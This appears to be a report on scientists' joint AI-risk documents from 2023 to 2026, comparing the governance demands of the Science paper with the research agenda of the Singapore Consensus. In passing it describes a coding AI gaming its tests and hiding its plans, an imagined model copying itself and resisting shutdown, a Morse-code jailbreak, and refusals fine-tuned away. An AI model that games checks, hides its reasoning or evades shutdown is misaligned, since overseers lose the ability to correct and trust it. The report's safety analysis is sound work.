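# From governance demands to technical research agendas in scientists' documents on AI risk, 2023–2025

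## The documents and the people behind them

Since the spring of 2023, groups of prominent computer scientists have issued joint documents on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Two are open letters, one is a paper in the journal *Science*, several are statements from small international meetings, and the longest are reports with a hundred or more contributors. Nearly all concern *frontier AI*, the few most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same names recur: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao (also a Turing Award winner), Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

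In May 2024 these seven, with eighteen co-authors, asked governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, and to make developers prove that their systems keep risks within acceptable limits. A year later, five of the seven helped lead the drafting of the Singapore Consensus, which lists technical research problems and excludes AI policy research from its scope. The scientists appear to have moved from asking for rules to asking for research, but it is unclear whether they did and, if so, why.

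### The documents in order of date

The earliest document is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute's president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute's staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban all AI research or products already on the market. A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. By 5 May there were 27,565, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

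From the start, they asked for research as well as rules. Besides the pause, they wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

A one-sentence statement followed two months later. Its 22 words, printed in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures and named no authority to act. The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open the discussion. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Song signed,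 as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of these three is on the pause letter's own list of its most prominent signatories. Presumably, some people who would not sign a call for a moratorium will sign a statement that commits them to nothing.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, were far more specific. They proposed a programme of technical research and a list of governance measures, from registration of frontier systems to powers to halt their development. The twenty-five authors include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the late economist Daniel Kahneman as well as machine-learning researchers. They circulated a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. The timing shows that they hoped to reach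 governments, whose summit on AI safety opened in Seoul the next day. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, presented the paper as a rebuke to leaders who had done too little since the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

Meanwhile, four of the scientists, Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell, had founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Each meeting usually lasts two or three days and ends in a joint statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, from Oxford in October 2023 to London in 2026. The statements make requests of states and developers but are not issued on behalf of any government. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025),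 from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, classes them as "Track 2", a diplomats' term for unofficial talks that run alongside official ones, and adds that such statements have informed official negotiations.

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, began with a mandate from the nations at the Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. It summarizes the evidence for decision-makers. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

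The last document, which is central to the puzzle, came from a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 of more than a hundred researchers, company employees and officials from eleven countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the result on 8 May in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an eight-member planning committee wrote a consultation draft, sent it to all participants, and revised it over several rounds to keep the points on which a diverse group broadly agreed. The writing coordinators included staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body.

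The organisers called the text a living document, and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a revision that July. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area of research to the original three. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, kept policy research out of scope, and described the consensus as "not a policy document".

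In sequence, the documents of different kinds alternate:

| Date | Document | Issued by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Open letter |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Open letter |
| October 2023 | Preprint of the *Science* paper | Bengio and colleagues | Consensus paper with recommendations |
| October 2023 | Oxford statement | IDAIS | Consensus statement with recommendations |
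| March 2024 | Beijing statement | IDAIS | Consensus statement with recommendations |
| May 2024 | *Science* paper | Bengio and colleagues | Consensus paper with recommendations |
| September 2024 | Venice statement | IDAIS | Consensus statement with recommendations |
| Early 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Independent experts under Bengio | Evidence report |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Song and colleagues | Research agenda |
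| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | IDAIS | Consensus statement with recommendations |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Bengio and colleagues | Evidence report |
| April 2026 | London statement | IDAIS | Consensus statement with recommendations |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, revised | Bengio and colleagues | Research agenda |

### Four kinds of document

An open letter is a short text that its organisers write and others sign, often in large numbers. Signatories must accept or reject the text as a whole, and it is addressed to the public as much as to officials. In a consensus paper with recommendations, a fixed group of authors argues a case, cites evidence and ends by saying what particular people should do. The IDAIS statements are shorter versions of this, with signatories instead of authors. An evidence report summarises what researchers have found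 and leaves the decision to the reader. A research agenda lists problems that scientists should work on but doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

Being named on a document implies a different commitment in each case. By putting his name to the *Science* paper, Russell endorsed its demands. As a member of the Singapore planning committee, he helped to draw up a list of worthwhile research. Ordinary contributors to the Singapore text committed themselves to even less, since the document presents all contributors as speaking for themselves and not for their employers. The evidence report's advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and a notice in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), an interim supplement to the report, states that the panel "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach".

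A missing demand is therefore weak evidence about what a document's authors believe. If an evidence report doesn't argue for licensing, that doesn't show that Bengio has turned against licensing. The same caution applies to a research agenda, though perhaps less strongly, because the people who met in Singapore could have chosen to write something else.

### The terms of the dispute

This report mainly compares *governance demands* with *research priorities*. A governance demand is a request that a government or international body require, forbid, license or enforce something, as in "Governments should make developers test for dangerous capabilities." A research priority is a scientific or engineering problem that somebody should study but no one is obliged to, as in "Better tests for dangerous capabilities are needed."

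The mildest of the governance demands is *registration*, which would require developers to report key facts about a frontier model, or the computing run that trains it, to a public authority. Before training a new model, for example, a company might have to file the amount of computing power and the sources of its data. *Licensing* goes further by requiring the authority's permission for development or deployment, much as drug manufacturers in most countries need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new drug.

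A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. Bengio and colleagues took the idea from aviation, medical devices and defence software. Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at biology. It would claim that the model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, present test results from outside experts, list the ways the claim could fail (a user might strip out the safeguards, for instance) and explain what would prevent each one. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, rather than on an official who wants to stop the release.

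A *red line* is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never have or show. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 set out several in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Their red line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's voluntary promise to apply specified safeguards if a specified dangerous capability appears. For example, a company might promise to offer a model only to vetted customers if the model proves able to break into well-defended computer networks. In the *Science* paper, if-then commitments are a stopgap until regulation is complete.

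Some of these words appear in both the governance demands and the research agendas. Song and colleagues list developing technical "red lines" or risk thresholds as an open research problem, which involves working out where a line should be and how to tell that a system has crossed it. The scientists in Beijing treated a red line as something for states to agree on and uphold. The Singapore text therefore contains some of the vocabulary of regulation but no demands.

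### Whether there was a shift

Whether scientists moved from demands to research depends first on whether the same people produced both kinds of document, and the overlap is mainly among those who led the work. Six of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee had co-written the *Science* paper: Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue, Zhang and Tegan Maharaj, a machine-learning researcher at Bengio's institute Mila. Sören Mindermann, the last-named author in *Science*, helped to coordinate the writing in Singapore, and another co-author, Jeff Clune, was a contributor. That makes eight of the twenty-five co-authors. Hinton, Yao and Hadfield are not on the 2025 list, though Yao joined the steering committee for the 2026 revision. Most of the other Singapore contributors had no part in the *Science* paper. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as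 staff of several governments' AI safety institutes.

The two documents are also different types of text, and a research agenda would contain few governance demands in any year. Two texts of the same type, written by mostly the same people, would be better evidence of a shift if only the earlier one contained such demands. The IDAIS statements come closest to allowing that comparison, since the series began before the Singapore Consensus and continued after it.

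There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The scientists may have given in to political pressure and dropped requests that governments no longer wanted to hear. They may have turned to research because rival companies and rival states could agree on it without threatening anyone's position. Enforceable limits may depend on measurements that do not yet exist, so the science of testing has to come first. Or the scientists may have used different documents for different purposes, and kept making their demands elsewhere.

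## What the 2023 and 2024 consensus paper asked of governments

In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a four-page paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set out what they called "a comprehensive plan", with technical research before governance. Their earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), has the same order. If scientists turned to research in 2025, they were turning to something they had already been asking for alongside regulation.

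Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to impose some duties on frontier developers immediately. They reserved licensing and the power to halt development for exceptionally capable future systems, and in 2024 they asked governments only to prepare those powers.

### The research agenda

Training a bigger model with more computing power tends to make it more capable, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this won't by itself make it safe. They list problems that need separate work, some of which concern how to build safe systems at all. Researchers don't yet know how to supervise a system that is good at finding the gaps in its supervision, for instance by giving false but convincing answers. They don't understand a large model's inner workings and can't make systems behave predictably in unfamiliar situations. Other problems on the list are reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many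 populations that AI will affect. Bengio and colleagues also want work on failures that researchers have seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system exploiting a weakness in its own shutdown mechanism.

The other group is about governing AI and limiting the damage when safety measures and governance fail. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities and for whether a model tends to use them, methods for assessing risk in a complicated society, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats.

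This work would help governments apply rules such as a ban on releasing any model that can talk a novice through making a dangerous virus. A test can show that a model has this ability, but showing that a model lacks it is much harder, because somebody may later find a better way to prompt the model or bring the ability out with a little extra training. A regulator with poor tests must therefore leave a wide safety margin and restrict models that seem to fall somewhat short of having the ability, including some that are harmless. With better tests, the regulator could narrow the margin, and the same rule would burden developers less.

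Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, because tests can easily miss a problem. They saw the limits of testing as a reason to regulate, rather than to wait for better tests.

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They suggested that governments use prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it) as well as grants. In the University of Oxford's press release, Hadfield said that one-third should be the minimum. The release also includes an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Because that estimate is based on publications rather than spending, it can't show how far any company was from spending a third.

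The budget request got a lot of attention in October 2023. *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (Mukherjee, 2023) opened with it, and TIME gave it as the first example of the paper's concrete recommendations. Public funders could meet the request by changing their own grants, and a company that ignored it would break no law, so it is not quite a governance demand.

### What regulators should require now

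For today's frontier systems, Bengio and colleagues say that regulators should mandate whistleblower protections, incident reporting, registration of key information on the systems and their datasets throughout their life cycle, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. These requirements would apply whether or not a system turns out to be dangerous.

The paper covers registration, records of supercomputer use, whistleblower protection and incident reporting in a single sentence, but the measures complement one another. Registration gives the regulator the company's own account of what it is building. Records of supercomputer use let the regulator check that account, because training a frontier model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for months. Employees often learn of a problem before anyone outside does, and they are more likely to report it if the law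 stops their employer from punishing them. Through incident reports, the regulator learns of failures that nobody caught in time.

Bengio and colleagues also say that regulators "can and should" make frontier developers give external auditors on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access to their models from the start of development. In a black-box test, the simplest kind, the tester types in questions and reads the answers. White-box access also lets auditors examine the model's internal workings, and fine-tuning access lets them train it further. Fine-tuning access is useful when a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A black-box tester who asks for help with a cyberattack sees a refusal, but an auditor with fine-tuning access can try to train the refusals away and find out whether the model still has the skill. Bengio and colleagues criticize recent policies for requiring, at most,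 that companies report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before deployment.

The safety case is the most demanding of the immediate duties. Bengio and colleagues reject the idea that a powerful frontier system is "safe unless proven unsafe", because current tests are weak and they doubt that governments can build expertise quickly enough to do all the technical evaluation themselves. The developer therefore has to argue that its system is safe, and its claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong. A claim such as "no tester obtained a working attack in these trials" would qualify, unlike "we take safety seriously".

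Under this arrangement, governments set the risk thresholds, write best practice into rules, employ experts and outside auditors to assess the safety cases, run independent evaluations, and hold developers liable if their claims prove false.

Bengio and colleagues think safety cases are politically workable even among people who disagree about how advanced AI will become. If a system has limited capabilities, its developer can easily show that it is safe, so a sceptic about rapid progress should expect the duty to be a light burden. This is a good argument, but it assumes that developers can show convincingly that a model is weak, and Bengio and colleagues say that current tests can't reliably do that.

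The paper's position on liability is more moderate. It says regulators should hold frontier developers and owners legally accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A company would therefore not have to pay for every harm its model causes, as it might under the strictest forms of liability. But a safety case has to identify potential hazards, so it would also be a record of what the company foresaw. A company that had listed the theft of its model as a hazard, for example, would find it hard to claim later that it had not foreseen the theft.

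These demands would require a much larger public body than any that existed in 2024. The University of Oxford contrasts the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA oversees a vast number of products and the paper's demands concern a handful of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on frontier systems and to spare small, predictable models and academic research from undue bureaucracy.

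### What governments should be ready to do

Bengio and colleagues write that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could get around human control. Governments must also be ready to limit these systems' autonomy in important social roles, stop companies from developing or deploying them if worrying capabilities appear, control access to them, and require security that could withstand state-backed hackers. These measures would last until adequate protections were ready.

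The paper asks governments to start building the capacity to use these powers immediately, which presumably means passing laws and hiring staff before the systems arrive. Under these proposals, the company with the most capable model of May 2024 would have had to register the model, admit auditors and present a safety case, but it would not have needed a licence.

The paper's sentence on licensing is about future systems, but summaries have tended to leave this out. IBTimes UK listed "Establishing a licensing system for building cutting-edge models" among the demands of the 2023 version, which reads as a call to license every frontier model now. The reporter may have had some basis for this in the paper's policy supplement, published alongside the preprint. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, the supplement recommended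 licensing and registering AI systems and giving regulators powers to audit and pause development, so it may well have been firmer than the paper.

Under the *Science* proposals, the power to halt is also conditional: a government would act in response to a worrying capability shown by a particular system. The pause letter would have stopped all training above a fixed level, regardless of test results. When Bengio and colleagues released the 2023 text, a co-author welcomed it online as the first joint expert statement on what governments and technology companies should do "aside from pausing AI".

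In practice, the immediate duties could differ little from the reserve powers. If a government can reject a safety case and forbid the model's release, the developer needs permission, even if nobody calls it a licence. Bengio and colleagues want risk assessments to have "enforceable consequences" and developers to address risks before taking high-risk actions. They don't say whether a company may carry on while officials are still reading its safety case. If it must wait, the regime for ordinary frontier models would be close to licensing.

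To connect the present duties with the future ones, the paper proposes policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. A legislature would decide in advance which requirements a model with a given ability must meet. If AI advances quickly, the strict requirements take effect without another vote, and if progress slows, the requirements relax. Legislators therefore need not agree on a forecast. Someone who expects dangerous systems in two years and someone who expects them in thirty could support the same law, because the second person doesn't expect its strict provisions to take effect for decades. The law would fail if a model passed a milestone undetected, so it relies heavily on the research into testing.

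### Company promises as a bridge

As a stopgap, the paper called for major AI companies to promptly make detailed if-then commitments, subject to independent scrutiny. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes much the same mechanism, which it calls "responsible capability scaling". Under it, a company should also be prepared to pause development or deployment if the promised safeguards are not in place.

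Bengio and colleagues say regulators should use the best of these commitments, along with other evidence, to inform standards for all companies. If one developer promised strong protection against theft, for example, its promise would help raise the requirement for its competitors.

Companies did write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found shared elements but also substantial differences. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophes, while xAI and Magic relied more than most on quantitative benchmarks. Such differences are to be expected when each company writes its own rules, and the consensus paper had called for regulators to follow with common ones.

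When the 2024 paper came out, Russell told the University of Oxford that it called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". He thought it ridiculous to complain that regulation stifles innovation, and said that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. He had held this position since at least October 2023, when Common Dreams printed part of the same statement, including the warning that advanced AI systems "are not toys". BetaKit likewise reported that the 2023 authors wanted companies to adopt scaling policies until regulation arrived, but not as a substitute for it.

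Co-author Philip Torr of Oxford wanted governments and companies to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Frank Hutter of Freiburg, another co-author, stressed that the world needs more AI research and said that the right regulation would give companies an economic reason to shift resources towards safety. In his view, the governance demands are partly a way to get the research done.

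The authors could speak freely about industry because it had taken no part, as the co-author noted in an online comment on the preprint. That is true of the leading AI laboratories as institutions, but some authors had business ties. Bengio and colleagues disclose that Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023.

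### An imagined model under these rules

Suppose a company plans a frontier model called Kestrel in a country that has adopted all the paper's recommendations. The model, the numbers and the details of the law are invented.

Before training starts, the company registers Kestrel. Bengio and colleagues don't say what the registration should contain, but *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) has a plausible list. It includes the expected start and end dates, amount of computation and capability level; a description of the training data, including any biological sequence data; the plan for monitoring risks during training; and the location and ownership of the computing cluster.

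A company might declare a training run of 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or 4 × 10^19 for the whole cluster, so the run should take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, about 145 days. If monitoring shows that the cluster has been fully busy for 200 days, the company has either trained a larger model than it declared or used the chips for something else. Officials can ask which it was, and whistleblower protection allows an engineer who knows the answer to tell them without losing her job.

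Auditors have been on site from the beginning. On day 90 the company gives them a copy of Kestrel, its partly trained model, which has already had some safety training. When the auditors ask it to attack a computer network, it refuses. They then fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing, and this copy breaks into one of ten lightly defended practice networks. This shows that Kestrel has some hacking skill that its refusals had hidden.

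The company must now address this in its safety case. It claims that customers won't be able to use Kestrel to break into networks, and cites trials in which outside testers tried and failed. It lists theft of the model as a hazard, because a thief could remove the refusals as the auditors did. To reduce that risk, it promises to tighten security and to run Kestrel only on its own servers. Government experts repeat some of the trials and ask for more, because ten practice networks are far too few to support a strong claim of safety. They eventually accept the case, and Kestrel goes on sale without a licence. If a customer later uses it to break into a hospital's network by a method the company should have foreseen, the safety case was wrong and the company is liable.

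A year later the company trains a successor, and the auditors find that it can break into well-defended networks unaided. The law lists this ability as a milestone, so stricter requirements take effect automatically, with no decision needed from a minister. The company must secure the model against state-level hackers and restrict access to approved users. If the successor had been no better at hacking than Kestrel, the lighter rules would have continued.

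The company meets the new requirements and resumes training. In a later test, the model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. Governments were supposed to have prepared for systems like this one, which could circumvent human control. The government halts development and deployment until the company has adequate protections. It may also require a licence before anyone in the country starts to develop a similar system.

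The paper leaves difficult choices to the people who would write the law, although the regime looks coherent when applied to a single model. They would have to decide what counts as a well-defended network or a worrying capability, and what evidence would justify lifting the halt. The example also involves only one country. A rival company abroad could keep training, so Sheila McIlraith of Toronto, another co-author quoted by the University of Oxford, wanted international agreements to restrict AI and enforce information sharing.

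### How the text changed between October 2023 and May 2024

The paper first appeared on 24 October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit, according to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It had 24 authors at that point. The version Bengio and colleagues first put online differs slightly from the preprint that followed, and both differ considerably from the text in *Science*.

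| Demand | First online version | Preprint | *Science* text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Require model registration | Require registration of frontier systems in development | Mandate registration of key information on systems and datasets throughout their life cycle |
| Access for testing | Regulators, before deployment | Regulators, before deployment | External auditors, with white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of development |
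| Burden of proof | No mention | Companies show that their plans keep risks acceptable | Companies make safety cases, which governments assess |
| Link to capability | Safety standards that depend on capabilities | Safety standards that depend on capabilities | Policies that trigger automatically at milestones |
| Licensing of exceptionally capable future systems | Be prepared to license | Be prepared to license | Be prepared to license |
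| Stopping such systems | Be prepared to pause development | Be prepared to halt development and deployment | Be prepared to halt development and deployment |
| Autonomy of such systems in key societal roles | No mention | Be prepared to restrict it | Be prepared to restrict it |

The largest addition is the safety case. The first online version doesn't mention the burden of proof, and the preprint has a single clause on it. In the *Science* version, a whole passage explains what a safety case contains and what governments should do with one. The audit demand also grew. The October 2023 version asked for regulators to have access before deployment, and by May 2024 the demand was for outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development.

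The paper's position on licensing did not change. Soon after the first version appeared, a revision replaced "pause" with "halt", perhaps to avoid confusion with the pause letter. "Halt" sounds harsher and less temporary, but in every version the measure lasts only until adequate protections are ready, so the more important change is that the revised paper would let governments stop deployment as well as development.

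Bengio and colleagues also softened a statement about existing law. In 2023 they wrote that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. In *Science* in 2024 they wrote that the frameworks for AI were "far less developed" and lagged behind the technology. Between the two versions came the Bletchley Declaration, a US executive order on AI and progress on the European Union's AI Act, all of which the later version cites. Bengio and colleagues still asked for no less than before, and they made most of their demands more specific.

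The same revision expanded the research agenda. In the first online version, "risk evaluations" was one of five problems in a single list and was covered in two sentences. The preprint had a sixth problem, inclusive AI development. For *Science*, the authors split the list in two and put the governance problems in their own group, with separate entries for testing what a model can do, testing what it is inclined to do, and assessing the risk to society. They were asking for stricter rules and more research into measurement at the same time.

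## What the Singapore Consensus contains and what it leaves out

The Singapore Consensus is only a research agenda, but it still covers most of the subjects that the scientists had wanted governments to regulate, including audits, red lines, incident reports and safety cases. It leaves out a few, such as licensing.

### How the 2025 text came about

The Singapore AI Safety Institute published the text twelve days after the April 2025 meeting, so most of its thirty-odd pages were presumably already in the planning committee's consultation draft. Participants commented on the draft in writing and in person.

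The committee based its draft on the first International AI Safety Report and thirteen research agendas, surveys and guidelines. The thirteen include the *Science* paper and documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Six of the committee's eight members had helped write the *Science* paper, so they knew what they were leaving out of the draft.

The other two members were Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Max Tegmark, who had signed the pause letter. Seven of the eight members had therefore asked governments for binding measures in 2023 or 2024.

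The wider group of contributors was more mixed and included employees of most of the leading American AI companies. Officials came from the EU AI Office and from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but the only American public servant listed worked for New York City. Several of Tegmark's colleagues at the Future of Life Institute also contributed.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's short announcement suggests that the organisers had chosen to focus on research before the meeting, and that policy wasn't left out because a participant objected. It describes a meeting to find agreement on technical research priorities and invites further comments from "the global research community". The committee may therefore never have considered a demand for licensing. Such a demand would probably have failed, since the committee kept only points of broad agreement and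 some of the people who had to agree worked for employers that would need the licences.

### The scope clause

In their introduction, Song and colleagues limit themselves to "technical AI safety research", meaning work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful, "excluding AI policy research". Read literally, that last phrase excludes only studies of policy, such as a comparison of licensing regimes, but the restriction to technical research also excludes demands for policy.

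The Singapore Consensus describes technical solutions as "necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI". It says people must also build a healthy AI ecosystem, study the risks, put safeguards in place and make them part of "effective risk management frameworks". This passage doesn't mention laws or regulators. A supporter of regulation could take the frameworks to include legal ones, while a company could take them to mean its own internal policies. The vagueness may have helped a diverse group agree on the wording.

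The Singapore Consensus calls for research on how to build audits into decision-making, whether companies' risk management works, and how institutions and norms should adapt as AI systems begin to act by themselves. Many universities would call some of this policy research. The committee seems to have included almost any question that a researcher could study, as long as the text didn't tell a government what to do with the answer.

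Song and colleagues also treat existing rules as background. To explain why risk assessment matters, they note that current regulations and company commitments already require it, citing the European Union's AI Act and policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They don't discuss whether those rules are strict enough.

The closest the introduction comes to a demand is Song and colleagues' statement that the world needs "accelerated investment in research" if safety is to keep up with commercial growth in AI capabilities. The *Science* paper asks for a third of AI research budgets, but the Singapore text gives no figure and doesn't say who should pay.

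### Assessment, development and control

The Singapore Consensus groups its research problems into three areas. One of them, *assessment*, means finding out how likely and how severe a harm would be. To show how tests can miss a danger, Song and colleagues mention a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. They want better ways to draw out such abilities, and efficient ways to infer that a model has a rare or suppressed ability when testers can't easily draw it out in the laboratory.

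Another problem is measuring how much a model helps a malicious user. In an *uplift study*, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed at a harmless stand-in task using only the internet, and 15 of another 50 succeed using both the internet and the model. The model appears to raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

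Assessment also includes *metrology*, the science of measurement. A test of whether a model is deceptive may pick up the model's skill at taking tests, fail to predict how the model behaves with real customers, or measure something that isn't really deception. Song and colleagues say that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They want ways to quantify AI risk without having to express the harm in money, as insurers' methods tend to require.

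*Development* is about building systems that deserve trust. It follows the usual engineering steps of specifying what people want, building it and checking the result. Even the first step is hard. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the system to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

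*Open-weight* models pose a problem in the building stage. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it and try to train away its refusals. According to Song and colleagues, a few dozen steps of training on harmful examples often undo the best current defences. They want safeguards that are harder to remove, perhaps built in during the earliest stage of training.

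The most ambitious proposal for checking is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. The proof gives complete certainty if its assumptions are true. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a frontier model's behaviour. Song and colleagues hope that researchers can start with smaller pieces, such as a program that an AI system has written or the software that confines that system.

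*Control*, in this text, means watching a system once it is running and stepping in when something goes wrong, such as by shutting it down or handing a decision to a person. Even a shutdown takes design work if the system is driving a car, because something else must take over the steering. Control also extends beyond the system itself to include methods for tracking which models and agents are in use, and research on how society can cope with accidents and misuse.

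The Singapore Consensus marks some of these problems as areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by sharing what they learn. It lists problems the contributors think are worth studying but doesn't rank them, so a funder with money for one project can't tell which they think should come first.

### The 2024 demands in the 2025 text

The table compares the main demands of 2024 with the Singapore text. All the demands come from the *Science* paper except the one about red lines, which comes from the Beijing IDAIS statement.

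| Demand in 2024 | Closest research problem in 2025 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give outside auditors on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of development | Secure infrastructure for outside auditors, and the level of access that each kind of test needs | The duty to admit auditors |
| Developers make safety cases and governments assess them | Ways to combine evidence into a safety case, and verification methods that supply the evidence | The duty to make a case, and the official who can reject it |
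| States agree on red lines and uphold them | Technical "red lines" or risk thresholds | The agreement between states |
| Developers register key information on systems and datasets | Tools to identify and track models, data and AI agents | The duty to report to an authority |
| Regulators monitor the use of supercomputers | Hardware that shows who is running what, and ways to track where AI chips go | The regulator |
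| Developers report incidents | Logs of what AI systems do, and shared systems for reporting serious incidents | The duty to report |
| Stricter policies take effect automatically at capability milestones | More precise measurement of capability thresholds | The policies |
| Companies make if-then commitments that outsiders can scrutinise | Ways to assess companies' risk management frameworks | The call for commitments |
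| Governments prepare to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems | Ways to train systems that have little or no autonomy | The power to restrict |
| Governments prepare to require security against state-backed hackers | Ways to protect high-security systems from internal and external threats | The power to require |
| Regulators protect whistleblowers | None | |
| The law holds developers and owners accountable for foreseeable harm | None | |
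| Governments prepare to license development | None | |
| Governments prepare to halt development and deployment | None | |

Some of these matches are close and others are loose. The idea of the safety case is almost unchanged, and Song and colleagues want research on the structured risk assessments that go into it. In their discussion of verification, they add that outsiders' limited access to AI systems often makes the evidence for a safety case harder to gather. In 2024 the safety case was also a requirement that developers had to meet, but the Singapore Consensus treats it as optional.

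The *Science* paper specified what access auditors should have, but Song and colleagues list "what level of access is appropriate for which evaluations" as an open question. They also want *double-blind* testing, in which the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't find out which tests the auditor runs. A company has good reason to keep auditors out if they could copy its model, and if it knows the tests, it can train the model to pass them.

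In the previous section's example, the law entitled auditors to copy the imaginary model Kestrel and train away its refusals. A researcher following the Singapore agenda would work out how auditors could do this without being able to steal the model, and whether they needed such deep access at all. Someone would still have to grant the auditors access.

An opponent of mandatory audits could quote this part of the text selectively to argue that nobody knows yet what an audit should involve. But Song and colleagues also say that methods for building secure audit infrastructure are "known to be possible", and that much of the remaining work is engineering. A government could require access now and refine the details later, as the *Science* paper recommends.

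Registration is the weakest match, because most of the monitoring tools in the Singapore text work from the outside, often after a model has spread. A developer might, for example, hide a mark in a model's weights so that investigators can later recognise a modified copy. This helps trace where a harmful open-weight model came from, but a regulator couldn't use it to learn that a company had begun training a new model. Hardware that reports who is running what would come closer to registration, if someone collected the reports.

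The Singapore Consensus proposes research on red lines but sets none itself, whereas the Beijing statement set out several. The two documents are compatible, because states can agree that AI systems must never replicate themselves while scientists are still working out how to detect self-replication.

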